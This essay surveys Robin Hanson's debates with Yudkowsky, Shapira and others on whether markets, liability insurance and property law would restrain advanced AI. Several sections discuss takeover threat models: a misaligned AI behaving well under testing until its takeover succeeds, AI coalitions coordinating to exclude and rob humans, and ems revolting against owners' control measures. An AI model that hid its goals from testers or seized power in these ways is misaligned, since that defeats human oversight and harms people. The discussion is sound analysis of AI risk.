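# Robin Hanson's debates on whether markets and law keep AI values in check

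## What Hanson claims and what his opponents deny

Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University and the author of the blog Overcoming Bias. He worked as an AI researcher for nine years before turning to economics, and since 2008 he has argued in public about what very capable AI will do to people. He thinks it will mostly behave tolerably, for roughly the same reasons that large companies do now. Customers can leave, courts can award damages, and nearly everyone who owns something wants property law to survive. If he is right, nobody has to work out how to give AI the right values before building it.

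His opponents hold that advanced AI poses a serious danger of human extinction or loss of control. Hanson often calls them "doomers"; "AI risk proponents" is more neutral. The most prominent is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who once shared the blog Overcoming Bias with Hanson and who called in 2023 for an indefinite worldwide shutdown of AI research. Ronny Fernandez took the AI risk side in a debate with Hanson the same year. Zvi Mowshowitz writes a long weekly post on AI news and shares much of Yudkowsky's worry. Liron Shapira hosts the podcast Doom Debates and has argued with Hanson in writing and live.

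Hanson promises a modest outcome. Summarising a 2023 conversation with him in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanania reports that Hanson expects artificial life to rule the planet eventually and to be not much like us. In his picture, people get something like a secure pension, keeping their lives and savings but no longer running things. He knows that many critics would call that a defeat even if every step went as he expects.

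### Terms

AI values are the goals and priorities that a system's actions serve, whether or not anyone chose them. If training rewards a chatbot for pleasing people and it ends up flattering them, then winning approval is among its values, even though its makers never asked for a flatterer. An AI is misaligned when its values conflict with what its makers or users want. (An AI that faithfully helps its owner defraud strangers is not misaligned in this sense. It is still a menace, which is one reason Hanson needs law as well as markets.)

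Foom is a scenario in which one AI system improves itself and very quickly goes from unimportant to stronger than the rest of the world. The term refers only to this growth, and foom would lead to extinction only if the system were also misaligned.

Locality is the question of whether rapid AI growth happens inside one project or across a whole economy. It is central to the debate because Hanson accepts that growth could become very fast but doubts that one project could far outpace everyone else. In *AI risk, again* (2023), quoted in Shapira's *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023), he writes that the world economy, which now doubles about every fifteen years, may at some point in the next few centuries go through a transition lasting roughly a decade and then double every few months. A fifteen-year doubling time is growth of a little under 5 percent a year, while doubling every three months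 would be sixteenfold growth a year. Muehlhauser's *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (2016) excerpts his description of the local case, in which a single AI and a small team, with resources that are tiny on a global scale, find one big innovation in software architecture and use it to race ahead.

An em is a whole-brain emulation, a computer copy of a particular human mind. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes an economy full of them. He thinks ems may long remain cheaper than other AI for many important tasks. He also regards them as far more human than other AI, so a future with ems in it frightens him less.

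The principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to serve your interests when you cannot watch everything they do. For example, the owner of a distant factory faces it with the factory's manager. Economists call the owner's losses from this problem "agency rents". In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*, Carlier and Davidson ask whether economists' models of the problem can help test how plausible AI risk scenarios are. The legal scholar Noam Kolt applies the theory to AI systems now on sale in *Governing AI Agents* (2026). Hanson accepts that AIs would extract agency rents. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), his reply to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, he lists factors that make the problem worse, including hidden actions and noisy information about results. He denies that the agent's intelligence is one of them. He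 says economists have not found that it is, though they have had no superhuman agents to study.

### How markets and law are supposed to work

Hanson makes his main argument about market pressure in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), a Quillette essay. He argues that many organisations supply many AIs, and that the best AI in each line of work has rivals about as good. Customers judge AIs partly on their conduct, so one that ignores instructions or embarrasses the company that bought it loses sales to one that doesn't. Makers expect this, so they monitor their AIs in ordinary use and test them in strange situations, which costs them less than losing customers. After many rounds of this, he concludes, makers and customers have "roughly chosen" the values implicit in what the AIs do.

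In Hanson's account, a buyer only has to notice that she prefers how one product behaves. Nobody has to write down a correct list of values or have a theory of what values are.

Hanson expects that mistakes will still happen, and that the worst will resemble military coups or managers stealing from a firm's owners. These would be very bad for those close by, but survivable for everyone else as long as each venture is a small part of the world. He relies heavily on the comparison with firms, arguing that a large organisation is already a superintelligence relative to any one person, and that competition between organisations keeps them bearable.

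While people own the AIs, the law makes owners and makers pay for the harm their systems do, so conduct that loses no sales can still cost them money. But a firm worth a billion dollars can lose at most a billion, so it has too little reason to guard against a disaster ten times that size. Hanson would extend liability law to failures that hurt outsiders more than the makers, and perhaps require the makers to carry insurance, which would give insurers a financial reason to inspect.

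Once AIs own property and do much of their trading with one another, awarding damages against human owners resolves few disputes. Hanson makes a different argument for this later stage in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), which is that such AIs will need some way to settle disputes among themselves. If they use the same law with people as with each other, he reasons, they will have their own reasons to want the rules that protect human savings.

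In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, posted the next day, Hanson argues that AIs would have reason not to keep the law for themselves while dropping it for humans. A coalition that strips one weak group of legal protection makes the next such coalition easier to assemble, and its members have to wonder who comes next. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, an essay by a reader partly persuaded by Hanson's idea, describes law as a very large group whose members commit in advance to side with whoever is under attack, so that anyone strong enough to rob a neighbour faces a stronger group. Neither argument requires AIs to be kind, but both require that no single AI be stronger than all the others combined. The essay says outright that an agent that strong need not worry about the law at all.

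Hanson also told the research group AI Impacts, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), that most effort on AI risk should wait, since people will know more later and have more resources to spend. He asked his interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 setting up a field to study nuclear war. He granted that if AI arrived all at once, in one place and beyond anyone's influence, only work done beforehand would be useful. At the time he thought human-level AI was at least a century away, a forecast that the seven years of progress since have made very hard to defend. His advice to wait depends a good deal on that forecast, though the mechanisms he describes do not.

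### Four premises

The claim that all this makes special work on AI values unnecessary, at least as a first step, rests on four premises.

1. *No single AI outgrows the rest.* Customers need a rival to switch to, and law works only where the law-abiding can overpower any lawbreaker, so both pressures fail without this one. In the conversation with Hanania, Hanson took up the fear of an all-powerful genie that wrecks the world while carrying out a careless wish, and replied that one genie among a million equals would have to avoid angering the others. A merger of all the AIs into one would break the premise as surely as a foom would; in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* Hanson calls that idea quite implausible. Yudkowsky holds that one AI could grow from something nobody notices into something that takes over the world.

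2. *Makers can shape and test behaviour.* Hanson says only "roughly". He allows that AIs may act oddly in unusual situations and deceive when they can get away with it, and answers that people do too, which is why employers test and monitor them. One reader on the forum LessWrong, under *What are reasonable AI fears?* (2023), replies that present technology comes nowhere near choosing an AI's values, even roughly.

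3. *Bad behaviour shows before it is irreversible.* A lost sale and a lawsuit both come after the fact, and they correct a maker only if there is time left for correction. Hanson thinks there will be: in a passage that *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand* reproduces, he calls a transition of about a decade plenty of time for ordinary testing to catch problems. Opponents, among them a commenter on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, expect a capable misaligned AI to do nothing that hurts its maker's revenue until its takeover has succeeded.

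4. *The law still binds once AIs hold most of the power.* Hanson attaches conditions to this. The AIs must gain power gradually and peacefully, respect the law at each step, and live mixed in with people. A commenter on *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* expects rival AI factions to use people as dupes for a while and dispose of them once the factions have settled their own conflict.

### Two questions that the debates run together

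Hanson claims that markets can choose AI values and that people are safe among AIs whose values differ from theirs. The first claim depends on AI makers being able to shape their systems' behaviour and notice problems early, while the second depends on the law continuing to bind the powerful.

Whether makers can control an AI's values and whether people will be safe from it are separate questions. If training methods are very bad at instilling values, market pressure fails, but people might still live safely among strange AIs under a common law, much as they live among foreigners whose religion they don't share. Even if makers become very good at giving customers what they want, people who aren't customers could still come to harm. So an opponent who shows that nobody can choose an AI's values has not yet shown that anyone will die as a result. Nor does Hanson's explanation of why the young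 don't rob pensioners show that AI companies control their products.

The philosopher David Chalmers wrote that if a powerful AI valued scientific progress and was merely neutral about human existence, people could not expect to survive in the long run. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson replied with three reasons to fear powerful strangers: an inherited fear of anyone unfamiliar, the prospect that richer newcomers will outbid others for scarce things such as a sea view, and the threat of war and theft. He argued that differing values matter mainly to the inherited fear, which he considered a poor guide in a world with contracts and treaties. Differing tastes reduce competition for sea views, since newcomers who prefer mountains won't be bidding for the coast. He would rely on better ways to make commitments and monitor what others do to guard against war and theft.

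When readers objected, Hanson added that he was not saying values make no difference, only that people's obsession with them distracts from keeping the peace. That is a fair point about foreigners, but Chalmers had in mind AIs far more capable than any foreigner, and the dispute is over whether contracts and treaties would restrain such AIs. According to a trilemma quoted in the comments on Mowshowitz's weekly post *AI #72*, free competition for resources, entities that can outcompete humans, and humans who survive or stay in control cannot all hold at once. This objection is about safety, and it would stand even if every AI had exactly the values its buyers ordered.

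Being safe from AI is also different from doing well with it. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a response to Hanson's case for law, agrees with him about many differences of taste but points out that AIs that want us to be happy would be much better than AIs that merely trade with us. Hanson can accept this. He claims that shared values aren't necessary for living with AI, which leaves open how valuable they would be if we could get them.

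### The exchanges in order

- Late 2008: Hanson and Yudkowsky debate foom on Overcoming Bias. The posts later appeared as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*.
- 10 October 2009: *Prefer Law to Values*.
- June 2011: Hanson and Yudkowsky debate in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, an event listed in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.
- 10 April 2019: *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*
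- 30 June 2022: *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*
- 3 March 2023: *AI risk, again*, followed by Shapira's written reply.
- 13 March 2023: the podcast with Hanania, *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*.
- 14 April 2023: *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*
- 17 April 2023: a podcast answering Yudkowsky's earlier appearance on the same show, Bankless' *Eliezer is Wrong. We're NOT Going to Die with Robin Hanson*.
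- 2023: the debate with Fernandez.
- July 2024: the live debate with Shapira, who published excerpts and second thoughts in *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*.

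## 2008 and 2009: the debate with Yudkowsky and the case for law over values

Most of Hanson and Yudkowsky's writing on their shared blog in late 2008 was about how fast an AI could grow. Fewer posts discussed what would keep an AI's behaviour tolerable, and some of the best exchanges on that question are in the comments. But the debate already included Hanson's case for insurance and shared institutions, along with the objections it still faces.

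The dispute over growth matters here because it bears on whether a single AI could pull far ahead of the others. In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky objected to Hanson's grouping of self-improving AI with farming and industry as one more growth speedup, because the choice of group nearly settles the conclusion. He expected AIs of different designs to have great trouble trading what they learned, so each improvement would stay inside the AI that made it and compound there. Hanson answered that commercial developers converge on standards, and that AIs would improve mostly by accumulating knowledge, which spreads, and much less through rare insights into design. Even twenty insights that each doubled a system's power would multiply it only about a millionfold, which he thought nowhere near enough to take over the world. In *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* (2013), the statistician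 Olle Häggström leaned somewhat towards Yudkowsky, partly because Hanson's growth forecasts rest on so few past speedups, but he did not claim to know who was right.

### Would testing reveal an AI's values?

Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean an AI whose goals are good for humanity. On 5 December 2008, in *Friendly Projects vs. Products*, Hanson pointed out that the term covers both the worry that whoever wins the race to build AI will treat the losers badly and the worry that the AI will turn on its makers. Rival projects can reduce the first risk by sharing information or buying shares in each other.

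Hanson thought makers had fairly strong reasons not to build something that would rebel against them. But he conceded that if a creation could be extremely destructive, its makers might receive a larger share of the gains from success than of the losses from failure, which could justify wider regulation. He thought the most likely cause of failure was bad judgement, with makers overestimating their control.

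When Yudkowsky said that rebellious creations were his main concern, Hanson added a paragraph to the post. He wrote that if every project took the danger seriously, they would isolate their creations, test their values and go slowly enough to keep track. The main problem would then be the most overconfident project leaders. He suggested that their overconfidence might be corrected with the help of prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes and the prices serve as forecasts.

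Yudkowsky replied that these precautions would fail even if everyone took them. Statisticians can generalise from a sample when new cases come from the same pool as the old ones, but he said this condition doesn't hold here, because a weak AI in a laboratory and a strong AI out in the world face different situations and have different options.

His other posts that month suggest two ways for a well-tested AI to go wrong. Its values might be wrong from the start without anyone noticing. An AI that learned to value happiness from pictures of smiling people might really value the shape of a smile, and the difference would become obvious only when it could fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. Its values might also change after the test. He expected a clumsily built AI to rewrite itself repeatedly, perhaps shifting its goals each time, until it became skilled enough to lock in whatever goals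 it had by then. He wanted a guarantee that would survive a billion self-modifications, and he admitted he didn't know how to get one.

Hanson asked why watching an AI develop through near-human levels, and slowing it down as needed, would tell its makers nothing useful about its later values. It was a good question, and the exchange printed in the book ends with it. When Yudkowsky listed his positions on 11 December, he repeated that testing can't guarantee an AI's values, but he said at the start that he was listing them without justification.

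Ordinary product testing is worthwhile even though it misses many faults, because makers find and fix those faults once the product is in use. The same testing would be far too weak if one missed fault could kill everyone. How much comfort Hanson can take from testing therefore depends on locality, meaning whether a failed AI would be a small part of the world or would be running it.

### Pit bulls and insurance

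In *Wrapping Up*, posted on 7 December, Hanson compared AI developers to people who keep pit bulls. He wrote that society should let you raise one only if you can pay enough damages when it hurts your neighbours. AI developers should likewise have to show that they could pay for the harm their creations might plausibly do, perhaps by carrying insurance. Insurers who feared large claims would then test the AI in harmful scenarios and slow its development where necessary.

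An invented example shows what the insurance adds. Suppose a firm with $10 billion in assets has an AI with a 1 percent chance of causing $50 billion of harm, and a $300 million test would remove the risk. The expected harm is $500 million, so the test is worth its price. But the firm can't pay out more than its $10 billion, so its expected payment is only $100 million. If it cares only about money, it skips the test and expects to come out $200 million ahead. Now suppose the law makes it insure against the full $50 billion. A fair premium is $500 million without the test and close to nothing with it, so the firm pays for the test.

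This works only if the insurer has the odds roughly right. With these figures, the test pays for itself when the insurer puts the chance of disaster above 0.6 percent ($300 million divided by $50 billion). An insurer who thinks the chance is 0.1 percent will charge $50 million, and the firm will skip the test. Hanson understood this weakness, since he read Yudkowsky as fearing that developers, insurers, regulators and judges would vastly underestimate the danger. He added that most AI researchers disagreed with Yudkowsky, and that if they came to agree, governments would probably regulate AI as severely as they regulate nuclear weapons.

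After extinction, nobody would be left to make or pay a claim, so an insurer that priced only its expected claims would charge nothing for that risk. Insurance might still help indirectly if the tests that insurers demand because of smaller disasters also catch whatever would cause extinction. That requires the dangerous AI to do something visibly wrong in a test first, which Yudkowsky said nobody could count on.

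### Would AIs have reasons to spare people?

In Hanson's argument, insurance restrains the makers of AIs, but for the period when AIs are too strong for their makers to restrain, he relied on the way strangers already cooperate. He wrote, for example, that he taught other people's children because someone paid him to. People cooperate on the largest scales, he argued, because they dislike risk, because fighting destroys the resources they fight over, and because property law lets both sides enforce deals that benefit both. He expected ems to leave humans alive mainly because exterminating them would threaten the institutions that keep peace among ems, and he applied the same argument to AIs.

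In the comments on *Total Tech Wars*, Yudkowsky had already said he expected an AI with a decisive lead to take over the universe if it valued doing so at 1,000 units and sharing its technology and trading at only 10. Hanson agreed that an AI that saw itself in a total war would fight. But he said Yudkowsky hadn't defined "unfriendly", and he didn't accept that AI would give anyone such a lead. If many AIs have similar strength, none of them can simply choose to take over.

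Yudkowsky needed a different argument for the case where no AI raced ahead of the others, and he gave it under *Wrapping Up*. He wrote that the AIs would still race ahead of humans as a group. Humans would be slow, defenceless and unproductive, and he argued that agreeing to exclude them from the system would be "a trivial coordination problem" for the AIs and hugely profitable.

"Unproductive" was a deliberate choice of word. Economists often point out that even someone who is worse at everything can gain from trade by doing whatever they are least bad at. Yudkowsky had replied on 3 December that trade has overheads, such as explaining the job, supervising it and checking the results, and that if a partner thinks slowly enough, these overheads exceed the value of the work. He also thought that AIs' improvements would be useless to biological brains, leaving humans like a country in which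 nobody can invest. Yudkowsky is probably right about wages, but the humans in Hanson's future live on savings, so they can be comfortable without being useful workers, provided the AIs respect their property.

Hanson replied that it is far from easy to exterminate one group while preserving the institutions that protect everyone else. He also asked why Yudkowsky assumed that an AI would be purely selfish just because nobody had designed it to be friendly.

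They then disagreed about whether purely selfish agents could run an economy. Yudkowsky thought that people keep their agreements partly out of an evolved sense of honour. Without it, he suggested, the police who now stop buses to collect bribes would shoot the passengers and loot the bodies. Hanson answered on 9 December in *Are AIs Homo Economicus?* that economists usually assume selfishness anyway, so they often can't tell whether the agents in their models are people or AIs. He wrote that selfish creatures might have to spend somewhat more on policing, but a global economy could survive just fine. He added that AIs might show each other the insides of their minds to prove that they meant their promises.

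Hanson has the stronger argument in that exchange, but it doesn't help his case much. Yudkowsky replied that he had been talking about selfish humans, who can't pay attention to everyone who might cheat them. An AI could watch all its investments at once and read its advisers' source code, so it would have much less trouble protecting itself. He said this was why he feared rapid growth even when many AIs shared in it, because they would find it easy to exclude humans from their legal systems. If AIs can prove their commitments to one another, they can presumably also prove that they intend to rob only humans. In the printed comments, Hanson responded to Yudkowsky's point about AIs redesigning themselves but not to his point about coordination.

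*Alignment as Institutional Design*, a 2026 paper that applies institutional economics to the components of an AI system, states the general principle that a property right makes theft cost more than trade without making anyone less greedy. For AIs considering whether to take human savings, much of the deterrent is the risk of damaging their own institutions, and that risk shrinks if they can find a reliable way to confine the theft to humans. Hanson was counting on them not finding one. One reader of his original post wanted "extremely strong arguments" before relying on inherited property rights, and suspected that economists overestimate how well their results apply beyond humans.

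### Property when the owners are weak

Carl Shulman had raised a similar problem two weeks earlier in a guest post, *"Evicting" Brain Emulations*. He started from Hanson's scenario, in which competition among cheaply copied ems pushes their wages down to subsistence while the owners of capital collect the returns. In Shulman's example, Google's servers house millions of copies of a programmer called Alice, all expert in one programming language. When a new language replaces it, copies of a programmer called Bob do the new work more cheaply, and the Alices can no longer pay for the hardware they run on. Eviction would kill them all, and Shulman doubted that they would accept it. He argued that the ability to fight depends more on numbers, skills and weapons than on legal title, so the ems would probably seize the capital unless somebody had a dependable way to control them. But anyone with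 that much control over ems could use them to take over the world.

Hanson replied with a list of ways to prevent revolts. Owners could fit the hardware with devices to track and disable it, introduce new versions gradually so that rebels couldn't coordinate, or have copies of the same mind own the hardware and shut it off. They could also choose ems with no history of revolting, even in simulated revolts. He didn't know which method would work best, "but I'll bet something will". He said none of this was remotely enough to produce a totalitarian world government. Shulman still thought these were powerful methods of control, and asked what would happen if a government project with a six-month lead used them.

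Screening minds by how they behave in simulated revolts is a way of choosing values, so property law in this scenario depends partly on somebody having selected agents who will tolerate it.

Hanson also wrote that people with ordinary personalities have lived in cultures that accepted mass slavery and the killing of old people who could no longer work, and that very few of those cultures were totalitarian. He meant that ems might accept eviction too. But these societies also withdrew protection from whole groups of people without collapsing, which counts against his expectation that AIs would spare humans to preserve their institutions.

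In *Two Visions of Heritage*, on 9 December, Hanson was more specific about which property rights he expected to last. He thought a legal system that gave most of the world's income to a few "ancients" would fail because nobody would enforce it. More limited rights, such as rights to land or sunlight, would probably survive because the newcomers would need them to keep the peace among themselves. These rights would give the ancients only a tiny fraction of future income, but the world would be so rich that this would be plenty to live on.

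Yudkowsky asked Hanson to explain step by step how a poor majority of AIs would replace a legal system that favoured the ancients, including what the AIs would be thinking. Hanson said he would consider writing a post about it. He needed an answer, because people would enter the transition owning almost everything. If Shulman was right that ems earn no better return on capital than other investors, human owners who kept reinvesting would keep a large share of the world's wealth for as long as the law held. Hanson expected the claims of a rich minority to fail but those of modest pensioners to last. Humans would start out as the rich minority, and for them to end up as modest pensioners, something would have to stop the majority partway through taking their property.

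The same post led to an argument about whether such a future would be any good. Hanson expected values to keep changing as they had in the past. Yudkowsky asked what good thing Hanson expected the future to contain if almost nobody in it valued that thing for its own sake. If the answer was "nothing", he wrote, people should accept almost any risk to prevent that future. Hanson said he was describing the universe as it is, not as he wanted it to be. As an example of changed values, he suggested that ems might be only mildly upset at dying if many recent copies of them survived, and said this didn't seem terrible to him.

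This is a gentle example, and it involves minds copied from people. Hanson could be relaxed about drift partly because he thought later AIs would inherit much of their content from human minds and culture, so their values would start near ours. Yudkowsky thought an AI with a haphazardly chosen goal would turn the galaxies into something like paperclips. How reassuring it is that values have always changed depends on who is right about where AI values come from.

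### Choosing a country to retire in

Hanson returned to the subject in October 2009, after asking his law and economics students what sort of robots they would like in the future. Most wanted them weak, stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. At a workshop around the same time, about two dozen experts were willing to accept very capable robots, but most agreed that it was very important for the robots to have the right values. Hanson thought both groups were focusing on the wrong thing.

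Hanson asked his readers to imagine having to leave their country and pick another. He wrote that they would want useful things at low prices, people they already knew and liked, and protection from robbery and violence. They would not look for a nation of short, sickly people, or choose one by how its citizens answered surveys about their values. He argued that while robots are not vastly more capable than people, people should want them to be law-abiding enough to settle disputes without violence and as able as possible, because able partners are worth more. Once robots are vastly more capable, the choice is more like picking a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills left to offer, so their main concern is that the locals respect their savings.

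Hanson allowed for some exceptions, since newcomers might vote to overturn the law that protects you or become unhappy enough to revolt. Both exceptions matter because they concern whether the newcomers want the law to continue. One reader asked why people who could build robots to value obeying the law shouldn't give them other good values too. The reader had a point, because Hanson's case shows that respect for law might be enough but gives no reason to leave out other good values.

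The comparison also leaves out that retirees can look at how a country has treated earlier retirees, and can go home if things turn out badly. The first people to live among vastly more capable AIs would have no such record and probably nowhere else to go.

A LessWrong user replied with a better argument for Hanson's position than Hanson's own, which was that outsiders can check whether someone has followed a rule much more easily than whether they have good values. You can predict that a chess grandmaster will beat you without being able to predict the moves. Similarly, if a very intelligent AI does something strange, you may not be able to tell whether it is serving your values in a clever way or serving something else. To find out, you would have to redo its calculations and trust its information.

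The reply's example was a company that gives its workers toilet breaks. It is hard enough to find out whether the company allowed the breaks that the law requires, and virtually impossible to find out whether its policy on breaks is the best possible one according to some agreed set of values. That is why societies control large organisations with laws and focus less on the values they profess. It also matters who is doing the checking, because almost everyone will have to trust an AI that somebody else built, though people who talk about giving AI the right values tend to imagine that "we" will be building it.

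This is a strong argument for rules as long as somebody can enforce them, and the reply applied it only to that case. It assumed that AI would improve gradually and that, for a long time, no single agent would become more powerful than all of human society. According to the reply, values might matter most if the first AI were so powerful that only its programmer had any say. Even if AI improves gradually, an inspector has to be able to find out what it did. Workers can tell an inspector that they got no breaks, but there may be no witness who understands what an AI did wrong.

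## Hanson's 2023 essays and the written replies

By 2019, Hanson kept meeting people who said they worried less about foom than before but had new, equally serious fears. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* he replied to one of them, Paul Christiano, who had described AIs that pursue easily measured goals, such as profit or fewer complaints, and others that quietly gain influence until people lose control. Hanson read this as a prediction of enormous agency rents. He thought it more plausible that people who delegate twice as much would lose about twice as much to self-serving agents and still be better off. He pointed out that losses are modest in economists' models, even though these usually assume perfectly rational agents. He suspected that a twelve-year-old monarch, for example, would do better with clever advisers.

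Armstrong (2019), in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, gave examples of child monarchs who did very badly. Richard III, the "protector" of Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed, and the chief administrator of Ayutthaya removed its ten-year-old king after 36 days. A commenter replied that such cases are evidence about the gap in ability only if child rulers fall more often than adult ones. That is fair, but Armstrong's main point still holds. Hanson drew his evidence from economics, where courts punish agents who go too far, but courts don't constrain an adviser who can depose a king.

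Carlier and Davidson searched at length for the models that Hanson's argument depends on. They report in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* that they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. The economist Daniel Garrett told them that anyone can write down a model in which an employer rewards some result without realising that one way of getting it would kill everyone. Economists rarely write such models because the conclusion follows so directly, so the lack of them is weak evidence of safety. Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that he didn't expect unusual rents. He thought ordinary rents would make AIs rich as a group, and he feared what they might later do with the money. Hanson had mentioned in his post that AIs might come to own most capital, but he had set this aside as a different worry.

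### Can growth trends say anything about extinction?

In early 2023 Hanson's Twitter feed was full of people saying that the makers of ChatGPT might have killed everyone. He restated his position on 3 March in *AI risk, again*, which began with his forecast of a decade-long transition to much faster growth. He argued that growth rates stay steady for long periods because nearly every innovation is tiny compared with the world economy. He granted that the three exceptions (the arrival of humans, farming and industry) each probably came from a single underlying innovation. But he said that large parts of the world sped up together in those cases, and he knew of no case in which one tiny part suddenly exterminated the rest.

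Shapira's reply, *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, mostly criticizes Hanson's method. He argued that if the United States accidentally dropped a 100-megaton bomb on New York, you'd judge whether everyone on Earth would die by working out the effects of the blast, not by consulting the history of economic growth. He asked what rule Hanson uses to decide when growth trends apply, and suspected that you can only find out by analysing the technology first. He gave no weight to Hanson's reminder that people have panicked about automation roughly every thirty years since the 1930s, because those machines were all well below human level.

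Hanson answered in the comments that Shapira had no other basis for estimating rates and was appealing only to uncertainty. Shapira's basis was a belief about computer science. He thought that programs able to steer the world into almost any state exist and are probably simple, so he saw no reason why it should take long to reach one. That belief concerns what somebody could eventually build, and it provides very little evidence about how fast one project would pull ahead of its rivals, which was what Hanson had asked.

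Hanson's own basis is thin, though, because he predicts a fourth transition from only three earlier ones. One reader pointed out that anyone doing this should expect to be wrong by a wide margin. Another used the same history against him, noting that modern humans started as perhaps a few thousand people in East Africa and that the industrial revolution began among a few million in Britain, while the other hominids are gone and few hunter-gatherers remain.

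Hanson had partly answered this in 2019. He wrote that humans displaced other species because those species couldn't share human innovations, whereas later innovations spread and benefited most of the world. This makes the history less reassuring than he suggests, because the right comparison depends on whether people can use what AIs invent. If they can, they are like countries that industrialised late, but if the important improvements are useless to biological brains, as Yudkowsky argued in 2008, they are closer to the hominids that humans displaced.

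### Large organisations and ordinary testing

Shapira was also unconvinced by Hanson's comparison between AIs and large organisations. He granted that organisations are superintelligent in a sense, but expected AI to be more like a hundred John von Neumanns thinking a hundred times faster than people do. He thought managing a firm teaches us very little about managing such an AI.

Hanson also expected a fast-growing AI to struggle with internal coordination, as big firms do. A LessWrong reader made the good point that Microsoft's chief executive can't rewire every employee's brain to raise the share price, but training adjusts every part of a neural network towards a single objective. The comparison helps Hanson a little too, since AI makers have a kind of control over their products that no employer has over staff. But that control covers only what they can measure, and Christiano's original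 worry was about things they can't measure.

Hanson repeated his advice to save most resources for later, comparing people today with people in 1500 trying to work out how to control twentieth-century weapons. Shapira agreed that nobody knew how to control advanced AI, but argued that people today, unlike those in 1500, were a decade or two away from something that would probably kill them all if they handled it badly. If Shapira's dates are even roughly right, saving most resources for later is poor advice.

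That leaves testing. Hanson thought a decade-long transition gave plenty of time for it. Commenters replied with two famous security flaws. Heartbleed went unnoticed for about two years in an encryption library used by most of the internet and maintained by one or two people. Log4Shell went unnoticed for about seven years, through fourteen versions of the software. Programmers patched both flaws after they were found. The examples show that ordinary testing can miss a serious fault for years, but not whether programmers could also patch a serious fault in an AI.

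The best point on Hanson's side came from a commenter who noticed that Shapira kept describing a single, enormously intelligent AI. Such an AI exists only after a foom, so its intelligence can't explain why its owners failed to notice its early growth, when it was still too weak to fool them.

Another commenter answered that nobody needs to be fooled. In 2023 AI companies had no agreed way to measure dangerous abilities and nothing that would automatically halt a training run. Suppose one company did have an automatic halt, and it was triggered. The staff examine the model and find the usual faults, but also that it is clearly better than every earlier model. Management decides to continue because the company doesn't know how far behind its next competitor is, and because some employees who think the caution is silly may leave and take the design with them.

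I find it hard to say that this story is less realistic than Hanson's, and competition plays opposite parts in the two.

 

Hanson says the fear of losing customers to a rival makes companies test carefully, while the commenter says the same fear makes them cut tests short. Which happens probably depends on whether customers can see the fault. Buyers will switch away from a rude chatbot, but they can't reject one over a danger that even its maker can't measure.

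A defender of Hanson's view said that firms track revenue in great detail and would soon investigate if customers left. A commenter who had written software replied that firms often can't tell which fault lost which sale, that switching is expensive, and that buyers rarely have more than a few comparable products to choose from. Someone else said that web browsers, search engines and databases each have three to five major products, and expected one AI to take at least 40 percent of the market. Five suppliers may be enough for an unhappy customer to leave, but they are hardly enough to ensure that a coup inside any one venture would affect only a small part of the world, as Hanson had also claimed.

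### Lawful capitalism

Six weeks later, in his Quillette essay, Hanson used the term "lawful capitalism" for the future he considers most likely, in which AI makers and their customers roughly choose the AIs' values.

One reader thought GPT-4 already supported his view. It behaved far better than it had before its makers trained it on human feedback, and better than Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which came from the same family of models. The reader acknowledged that the good behaviour might be deception but thought that unlikely. The comparison is decent evidence that makers can change how an AI behaves in ordinary use. Other readers objected that a rough match with human values might not be good enough in a far more capable system, and GPT-4's behaviour couldn't settle that question.

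In the essay, Hanson is more pessimistic about money than his talk of comfortable retirement suggests. He divides the world into the AIs, the people who own AIs or the things AIs need (hardware, energy, patents, land), and everyone else. Almost everyone today is in the last group. He writes that if AI suddenly took over the economy, these people would lose most of their wealth, including their ability to earn a living, and that without enough charity most humans might starve.

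Hanson doubts that local taxes would fix this, because the new economy might be concentrated in a few places. He would rather have people, or benefactors acting for them, buy "robots-took-most-jobs insurance". The policies would pay out only if AI had suddenly taken most jobs, and the money would come from a worldwide portfolio of the assets AIs need. The idea is clever because those assets would soar in value just when the policies paid out. But somebody has to buy the policies beforehand, and courts have to make the owners of the new wealth honour them.

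Hanson thinks that if AIs revolted only to free themselves, their owners would lose little, because AIs are easy to copy and competition would hold their wages near subsistence. So he advises against enslaving any AI that might resent it. In what he calls a "grabbier" revolution, a coalition of AIs and their allies would seize other property too, and most humans might die. He says such revolutions have happened before and remain possible with or without AI, but he expects shared institutions to keep them rare.

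### The odds of foom

Hanson puts the chance of foom at much less than 1 percent. His reason is that several things, each unlikely in his view, would have to happen together:

- A single advance is far larger than the advances before it.
- It improves abilities across a very wide range of tasks.
- One project keeps it secret for a long time.
- The AI becomes an agent with goals of its own.
- Those goals change radically as it grows.
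- Owners who test and monitor it heavily fail to notice.

Agency no longer belongs on a list of unlikely events. A reader predicted in 2023 that people would build agents simply by calling a language model over and over, and Kolt describes companies that now sell agents able to browse the internet and carry out complex tasks with little human involvement. (Hanson could still say that an agent working on a customer's errand is a long way from one with its own plans.)

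Critics also said that the goals don't have to change, because an AI can be misaligned before it grows. Hanson seems to include the change because he assumes testing has already shown the earlier goals to be good. He had been more careful in March, when he allowed that a system might form hidden intentions before its explosion. Another reader thought the first two items were closely linked, since an AI that is good at improving itself would also make fast progress in many other areas.

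Hanson doesn't give a probability for each item, but invented numbers can illustrate how much these objections matter. If each of the six has a 40 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all six is about 0.4 percent. That rises to about 3.6 percent, roughly nine times as high, if agency is certain, a very large advance has an 80 percent chance of being broad, and the change of goals is replaced with a 70 percent chance that the AI is misaligned for any reason.

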